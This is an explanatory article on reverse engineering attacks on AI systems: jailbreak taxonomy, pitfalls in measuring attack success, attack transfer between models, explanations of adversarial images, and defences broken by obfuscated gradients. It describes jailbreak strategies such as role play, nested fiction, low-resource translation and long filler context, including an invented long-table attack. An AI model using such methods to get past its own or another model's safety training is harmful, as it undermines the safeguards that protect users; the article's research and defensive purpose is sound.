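# Reverse engineering attacks on AI systems to design new adversarial tests

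## What it means to reverse engineer an attack

Reverse engineering an attack on an AI system means working out why the attack succeeds. Security researchers publish attacks, usually with success rates, and other researchers study why they work. A general explanation may suggest new inputs that make other systems fail in the same way. An adversarial test is an input or procedure designed to expose a failure in an AI system, ideally before someone exploits it. Researchers have reverse engineered attacks on image classifiers, programs that play board games, chatbots, and AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools.

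### The attacks and the words for them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST, the US standards institute. Only a few of its terms matter here.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A faint pattern added to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it as something else. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, trace the word to software security, where it means getting past the restrictions a manufacturer put on a system. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. The user is usually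 the victim of a prompt injection but is the attacker in a jailbreak.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box access means access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and to its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker can use the gradients to guide the search for a damaging input. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs, as an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot does, so the attacker has to search by trial and error.

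A method is the procedure that produces attack inputs. A principle is a stated reason why the method works, general enough to suggest different methods. Someone develops an attack on the source model and then tries it on the target model. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of test cases that the judge classifies as successful. Universality measures how many different requests one attack input works for on the same model.

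### The precedent in software security

Software engineers were learning from old attacks long before chatbots existed. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, the manual for a tool that searches program code, defines variant analysis as using a known vulnerability "as a seed to find similar problems in your code". This works because programmers tend to repeat a mistake or to fix it in one place and leave it in another.

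Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, has tracked how often attackers exploit variants of known flaws. It studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reported that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 such variants among 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022. For the full year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 of 41, and 8 of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021.

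The share of variants rose from 25% to 41% in two years. Google lists several possible reasons, including that defenders got better at recognising variants, so the rise does not show that attackers came to rely more on old bugs. The counts also leave out undetected zero-days. The 2022 share is the latest available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 exploited zero-days in 2025 but gives no figure for variants.

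A family of bugs in Internet Explorer shows how little an old attack may need to change to become a new one. The browser's old script engine had a component that released memory once a program no longer needed it, but it failed to track certain variables, so a malicious script could hold on to memory after the engine had released it. Attackers exploited four flaws of this type in about two years, and Google attributed all four to the same group. Stone showed, with code for each, that the untracked variable was in a different place each time and that moving from one exploit to another could take a change of a line or two. One of Microsoft's patches did not stop the exploit that had prompted it.

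Stone divides the work that would have prevented this into stages. Root cause analysis identifies the underlying flaw rather than the route one attacker took to it. Variant analysis looks for the same flaw elsewhere. Patch analysis compares the fix with the root cause. An iPhone bug from 2022 shows what happens without patch analysis. Apple's earlier fix checked that a size was below a maximum but didn't check it against a minimum. AI defences have failed in a similar way. They stopped the known attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face.

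An old bug can also help find a new one without supplying a principle. Google Project Zero (2024) described Big Sleep, an AI agent it built with Google DeepMind. The team showed the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems. The starting theory was "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere". The agent found a serious flaw in code that mishandled a special value of −1. The team then spent 150 processor-hours on fuzzing, which bombards a program with machine-made inputs, and did not find the flaw. The flaw was only loosely related to the change that prompted the search. The old bug was useful because it gave the agent a place to start reading, but nobody could have deduced the new flaw from it.

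Variant analysis is manageable in software partly because the root cause of a bug is a piece of code that an engineer can read, correct and test again. A neural network has billions of weights and no faulty line among them, so any explanation of why a jailbreak works is a hypothesis that has to be tested by experiment.

### From a working attack to a tested cause

Reverse engineering an attack starts with reproducing it, because a second attempt may not match the published success rate. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used software to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks under matched settings. The new success rates ranged from 16 percentage points below the published ones to 20 above.

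Next, researchers remove parts of the attack to see which ones matter, a procedure known as ablation. For example, a jailbreak might combine a fictional frame, a formatting instruction and a string of odd characters. Researchers run it without each part in turn to see which removals make it less effective. The results can mislead them if two parts do the same job, because removing only one may have little effect. Both parts then look useless until researchers remove them together.

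The next step is to state why the attack works, specifically enough that the explanation could be proved wrong. "The prompt confuses the model" is too vague because it fits every successful attack and rules out no result. A useful explanation implies something nobody has yet observed, such as that an attack with different wording should work, or that a small change should break the original. The final step is to test that prediction on a system that wasn't used to form the explanation.

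Yu and colleagues went through much of this sequence. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts, mostly from online forums, and sorted them into five categories and ten patterns, such as asking the model to play a character or claiming that the request is only research. Two people applied the scheme separately and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.873, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The researchers used an ablation to identify three strategies for changing a prompt. They then built a system in which a language model repeatedly applied such changes and checked the target's replies. It got 729 of 766 previously failed prompts to work.

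That is strong evidence that the strategies are useful, but weaker evidence about why they work. "Role play" describes what a group of successful prompts have in common, not why a model complies with them. A system that keeps trying also succeeds some of the time just through repetition, and the result of 729 out of 766 does not show how much was due to repetition and how much to the strategies.

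### Input, method and principle transfer

"The attack transfers" can mean different things, and notation helps distinguish them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents a jailbreaking method as a process $\mathcal{T}$ that takes a system $L_0$, some practice requests $D_0$ and a judge $J_0$, and returns a set of transformations. Each transformation turns a plain request $P$ into an altered request $P'$.

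Input transfer means using a finished text, image or trained opponent unchanged on another system $L$. In most papers on jailbreaks, "transferability" has this meaning. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), for example, defines it as the ability of a prompt optimised for one model to induce harmful behaviour in others. The success rate is often modest. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared methods in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, and the method whose prompts transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that success on the target depends on how strong the jailbreak was on the source model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They could also increase success on the target by training the source model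 on the target's answers to harmless requests.

Method transfer means keeping $\mathcal{T}$ and running it again with the new system in place of $L_0$. The resulting inputs may look nothing like the old ones. Principle transfer means replacing $\mathcal{T}$ with a different method, built from the explanation, that works where the old method fails or had never been tried. Only principle transfer uses the explanation, and even then a success can be misleading, as a numerical example shows.

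### An invented example with two models

This example is invented, including the counts. Models A and B are chatbots from different companies, and the test set is 100 requests that both should refuse. A published attack on Model A uses a search program that tries many passages of dull filler text, puts each one before a request, and keeps the passage after which Model A complies most often. The search uses only requests outside the test set.

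Researchers find that replacing sentences in the winning passage has little effect, but shortening the passage makes the attack fail. They propose that the more text comes before a request, the less reliably the model refuses. They use this principle to build a new attack that has no filler passage and needs no search. The attack is a very long table of harmless entries with the request in the last row. As a control, they move the request to the first row of the same table, which removes the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same. Every test allows one response per request, and the same careful judge scores all the responses.

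| Test | Successes on Model A | Successes on Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Old input, unchanged | 71 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Method rerun on Model B | – | 52 of 100 |
| New attack from the principle | 63 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Control: request in the first row | 6 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Model B complies with 4 of the 100 requests when they are sent directly, with no attack, and with 9 when the old passage is used. Chance alone can easily shift counts of this size by 2 or 3 in either direction, so the difference is poor evidence that the input transfers to Model B at all. It is also poor evidence that Model B is safe, because the passage was just long enough to work on Model A, and Model B may need a longer one.

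The rerun supports that guess. When the program searches against Model B, it settles on a passage three times as long and scores 52, so Model B has a weakness that this search can find. The score doesn't show whether it is the same weakness, because the search keeps any passage that works, and this one might affect Model B through its wording rather than its length.

The new attack scored 44, a result that the researchers predicted from the principle and that the old input could not produce. But Model B may handle tables badly wherever the request sits. The control tests this explanation, and the fall from 44 to 10 counts heavily against it. If the control had scored 40, the table itself would have explained the attack's success, and the researchers would have found an effective attack despite starting from a mistaken theory.

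Even 10 does not rule out another explanation. Moving the request from the last row to the first puts less text before it, but also puts it further from the point where the model begins its answer. Either change could account for the drop. A further test, with long runs of harmless rows both before and after the request, would separate the two explanations. The results also cover only two models. If both companies trained on similar data, success on Model B is weak evidence about a third model built in some other way.

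### How success rates mislead

The example assumed one response per request and a judge that makes no mistakes. Published studies rarely have both. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate comparable quantities. Their example of a failure is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Measurement validity requires that each rate measures what it is supposed to measure.

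Unequal numbers of attempts break the first condition. If a request has a fixed chance $p$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, and at least one of 392 about 98% of the time. The number 392 comes from a real comparison of two methods. Generation Exploitation, which samples answers under many different settings, had a reported success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, which searches for a string to append to a request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation's success was judged on the best of 392 responses per request, while GCG's was judged on a single response.

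They also sent requests with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks on that model, with about 50 attempts each, and the best of them reached 88%. The two studies used somewhat different judges, so the five-point gap means little in itself. But most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier study scored below 60%, and anyone who claims that such a method exploits a particular weakness should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

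The number of attempts allowed can even reverse how two attacks rank. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna. A single prompt that nests the request in layers of fiction scored 32% with one response, while a method that keeps rephrasing the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When each was allowed up to five responses, the fiction prompt rose to 66% and rephrasing fell to 16%. The change also cut the number of starting points for rephrasing from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

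The choice of judge can also distort an attack's measured success rate. The simplest judge searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. In the same study, translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, had a 96.0% success rate under that rule and 2.7% under a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses were translations of the request back into English, which contained no refusal but gave no help. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the stricter judge against human labels, so 2.7% should not be taken as the true rate, but the translations alone are enough to discredit the 96.0% figure.

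Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had met the same problem two years earlier. They tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic against GPT-4 and got outputs that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their answer was StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with a scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

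"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but contains nothing useful. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from people, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two rankings.

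Many jailbroken answers contain nothing useful, and Souly and colleagues tested whether this is because jailbreaks make models less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any difference in its scores had to come from ability rather than willingness. They also wrapped harmless exam questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to lower the quality of the answers. If the judge scoring the answers is lenient, a researcher reverse engineering an attack may try to explain how it gets past safety training when all it does is scramble the model's output.

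Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems. Suppose a judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly passes a share $f$ of failures. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and passes 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

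If the more lenient of those judges were used to score Model B in the invented example, the direct requests would rise from 4 successes to about 32, and the new attack from 44 to about 56. The attack would still look better than no attack, but the gap would shrink from 40 to 24. Judging errors shrink real differences in this way when they are equally common on every test. When they are more common on some tests than others, they can create differences where none exist, which is a real risk if a new attack produces stranger text than the old one did.

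Choosing the best result afterwards also inflates success rates. When Souly and colleagues picked the jailbreak that had done best on each request, average scores on three models were between 0.95 and 0.99, though no single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any of them. The higher figures fairly describe an attacker who can try every jailbreak and recognise success, but they overstate how well any one method works. Picking the best result also makes it more likely that a judge's error is counted as a success. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of useless answers and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one in a batch of 20 useless answers about 64% of the time.

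Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Searching the responses for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a stricter judge gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand found real successes for about 42% of the requests. They recommend testing unaltered requests with the same settings and number of attempts as the attack, and reporting how success grows with the number of attempts.

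## Adversarial images and the search for their cause

In 2013 researchers at Google and elsewhere found that they could make neural networks mislabel any image they tried by changing it in ways people could barely see. Nobody knew why this worked. Over the next six years researchers proposed two main explanations, the first of which led to a much faster attack.

### A slow search for small changes

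Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Take an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$, and a wrong label $l$. They wanted the smallest change $r$ for which $f(x+r)=l$. Nobody can solve that exactly for a deep network, so they minimised

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

instead. The loss is small when the network favours the wrong label, and $c$ sets how heavily to penalise the change. They ran a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, with different values of $c$ until they had a small change that still produced the wrong label. They had to repeat the whole search for every image.

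The attack worked on every network studied. It caused AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, to label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left it at 51%.

They also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit images. Adversarial examples made for the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size, so input transfer was weak. But when they enlarged the same changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The original search had stopped as soon as the first network misclassified the image, which left little margin for differences between the networks. The increase suggests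 that both networks were vulnerable to changes in roughly the same direction.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, so rare that a random test image is almost never one, yet so dense that nearly every image has one close to it.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny scattered pockets, partly because it makes it surprising that they transfer between separately trained networks, which would need to have pockets in the same places. They argued for a simpler cause that is present even in linear models.

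A linear classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Changing the image by $\eta$ changes the score from $w\cdot x$ to

$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta.$$

Suppose no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. In symbols, $\eta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Every term in $w\cdot\eta$ is then positive, and the score rises by

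$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. Adding pixels doesn't make the change to any one of them more visible, but it does increase the total effect.

In an invented example, an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, or about 1% of the full range. Changing one pixel can move the score by only 0.0005, but changing all of them can move it by 5. If the image starts with a score of 2, which the usual logistic formula converts to an 88% probability of "cat", the attacker can change each pixel in the direction that lowers the score and bring it down to −3, a probability of about 5%.

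Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by about 0.05, a hundredth as much as a perfectly aligned change, which is why noise is a poor attack. With the same weights but only 100 pixels, even a perfectly aligned change would move the score by 0.05.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they were close enough. Engineers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and let $g=\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)$ be its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small change $\eta$,

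$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\eta\cdot g.$$

This is the linear problem again, with $g$ in place of $w$. The most damaging change within the limit is therefore

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g),$$

which Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient calculation per image, where the earlier attack took a full search.

A deep network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with $\epsilon=0.25$, a change that leaves them readable, and its average confidence was 97.6%. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9%. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph. The attack also took little enough computation to use during training, which made adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them) a practical defence.

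Goodfellow and colleagues could test this explanation. If direction is what matters, moving further in the same direction should preserve the wrong answer. It did over a wide range of $\epsilon$, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. The explanation also accounts for transfer between models, because a change tends to harm any model whose gradient points in roughly the same direction.

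Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that different networks give the same wrong label because each resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified an altered digit, the linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points it has learned. This network is much less linear, and its average confidence was only 1.2% when the attack caused an error. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

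### Where the linear explanation falls short

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, with a different slope in each region. The straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crossed many of these regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The study concluded that this falsified the linear explanation.

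That claim seems too strong. The crossings rule out a single linear formula along the whole line, but counting them doesn't measure how much the slope changes, and neighbouring regions can have very similar slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves described their network's outputs as piecewise linear.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raised two other objections that are harder to answer. They pointed out that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that classifiers built to be less linear have not turned out more robust, although reducing linearity should help if it were the main cause.

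The fast gradient sign method works despite these problems with the linearity explanation because it only needs the gradient at the original image to point in a direction that increases the model's error. Its success is therefore decent evidence that small aligned changes add up. It is weak evidence that linearity is the main reason networks are vulnerable, since a gradient attack would also be expected to work under other explanations. Later researchers improved the method by assuming less linearity. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit.

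The linear explanation shows how a network's sensitivities can add up, but not why the network became sensitive to patterns that people can't see.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers learn the patterns because they help predict the correct label. Training rewards only accuracy, so if a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as ears do, training does not favor the ears.

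To make this precise, they considered two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number (scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1). A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

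$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can remove or reverse the feature's correlation with the label. On this account, an adversarial image of a dog contains real evidence for another class, in a form that people don't perceive.

Their main experiment tested whether such evidence is enough to learn from:

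1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. Pick a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "dog becomes frog".
3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Relabel the altered image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog now carries the label "frog".
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these altered, relabelled images only.
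6. Test the new classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the second should learn nothing useful about real images. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a nine-class version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
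|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives lower figures but more convincing evidence. Under that rule, every training image has a label that doesn't match what a person sees in it. All the dogs, for example, are labeled "frog". A classifier that relied on visible shapes would therefore call real dogs frogs and do worse than guessing. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the small changes.

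Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Under a small attack, this network kept 48.2% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original images, so part of the vulnerability must come from the data.

This offers a simple explanation of input transfer: two networks trained on similar data tend to find the same faint but predictive patterns, so an image altered to carry those patterns can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made on that ResNet-50. This is what the explanation predicts,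 though five designs is a small sample.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered images might also contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a linear model on robust features alone. When the targets were random, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, well above guessing, so robust features account for part of the 63.3%. When they followed a fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, below guessing, so robust features do not explain the 43.7% result.

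*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises a more fundamental objection, that learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that adversarial changes contain useful features. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, without altering them. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels still scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Labels from a trained model carry information about that model even when they are wrong, and a second model can recover some of what the first one learned.

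Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this kind of copying was their own hypothesis in other words, since the second model can learn useful features only if the first one used them. They also pointed to a dataset on which the copying fails.

That dataset came from a third critic. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images that fool one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, still give the correct answer. His attack minimises

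$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big],$$

so it avoids any change that would also push the other networks towards the target class. The images fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but worked on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD images. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary images right, against 23.7% with PGD images under the same settings. It had mostly learned the false rule, and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

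Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise without any non-robust features in the data. He trained a network to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network had distorted its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 was enough to flip almost every answer.

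Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They were right that Nakkiran's images support their account of transfer, because the images from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool it. But the original paper's title was broader than the claim they defended. Some adversarial examples are bugs, and the kind an attacker finds depends on the search method.

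### What predicts transfer between classifiers

Similar features explain why transfer happens at all, but not how much to expect from a particular pair of models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked this out with the same linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues had used. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the source model's loss and $g$ that of the target's. If the attacker may make a change of total length $\epsilon$, the best change against the source model is $\epsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|$. Its effect on the target's loss is then approximately

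$$\Delta\ell\approx\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|}=\epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients.

Two of their three predictors come directly from this formula. The size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|$, determines the maximum damage an attack of a given length could do. Gradient alignment, $\cos\varphi$, is the fraction of that damage done by an attack made on the source model. If a white-box attack would raise the target's loss by 5, an attack made on a source model with an alignment of 0.6 would raise it by 3, and one made on a source model with an alignment of 0.1 would raise it by 0.5.

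Their third predictor is the variability of the source model's loss, or how much the loss at a given point changes when someone retrains the model on a fresh sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, an attack may have exploited a chance feature of one training run.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and on software that detects malicious Android apps, training the source and target models on separate data. For each learning algorithm, they trained a simpler version and a more complex one. The complex versions were easier to attack, but the simple ones made better source models because their losses were smoother and more stable. On the digits, simple source models did about as well with a fifth of the training data. Alignment also correlated with how much of the white-box damage carried over to the target.

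The advice to use a simple source model has limits. When Demontis and colleagues attacked the training data instead of the finished classifier, the best source models were generally those whose complexity matched the target's. Complexity can also be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm. An attacker with black-box access can't calculate gradient alignment, because that requires the target's gradient.

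### Superposition as a common mechanism

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction (of length 1), the network's reading of feature $j$ is

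$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Few features are active on ordinary images, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, shifting each by 0.1 in the right direction adds 1 to the reading for "dog". The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure. They suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because adversarial changes activate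 combinations of useful features that interfere with one another.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the layout of its features, and PGD's attacks closely matched it. This is not very surprising, since the gradient of a linear network already gives the best direction. Their transfer result is more informative. The rate at which attacks transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature layouts became more alike. They also found the expected structure in attacks on larger image classifiers into which they had inserted a narrow layer. They present superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

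The superposition explanation and the account that Ilyas and colleagues gave can both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects them. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. On synthetic data where the researchers chose beforehand which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

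Nakkiran's bugs still need a separate explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them as a distinct class, blind spots in one set of weights. This distinction can help test designers judge which adversarial images are likely to work on a new model. An image that exploits features common to many models may expose a weakness in the new one, but an image that exploits a blind spot in one model's weights will probably fail on others, however well it worked on the source model.

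## Broken image defences and the general attacks they led to

By 2018, PGD and similar gradient attacks were the standard test for image classifiers, and designers of new defences often reported that these attacks failed against their models. An attack can fail because the model has no adversarial examples within the allowed limit, or because the attack can't find the ones that exist. Researchers who investigated the failures mostly found that adversarial examples did exist, and working out why each attack had missed them gave the researchers techniques they could use on other defences.

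### Gradient masking

If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, PGD fails to find a small damaging change even when one exists. This is called gradient masking, and it hides a model's adversarial examples only from attacks that use the gradient.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" and showed a way around it. The attacker trains a second model to imitate the target, then uses that model's gradients to make adversarial examples that often fool the target too. One defended model misclassified up to 71.25% of these images. The attack also defeated defensive distillation, which makes a model insensitive to very small changes. It failed against a model trained to withstand larger changes, which suggests that this model's resistance did not come from masking.

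Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They called the effect obfuscated gradients and found three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence is randomised, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that process an image many times in a row, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

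They also listed five results that should make a designer suspicious:

- A one-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, does better than an attack that takes many steps. The longer attack should be at least as strong, so it is probably getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole image.
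- Trying 100,000 or more random changes turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Designers can run all of these checks without inventing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues warned that the checks may not catch every case of gradient masking.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each one under the threat model its designers had specified (the dataset, the limit on changes and the attacker's knowledge), so that a successful attack would contradict the designers' claims.

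Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely, by the researchers' count, and one partly.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image, or removes parts and rebuilds them | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial images by their distance from neighbouring examples | 5% |
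| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image and adds a border at random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on adversarial examples | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's adversarial examples | 15% |

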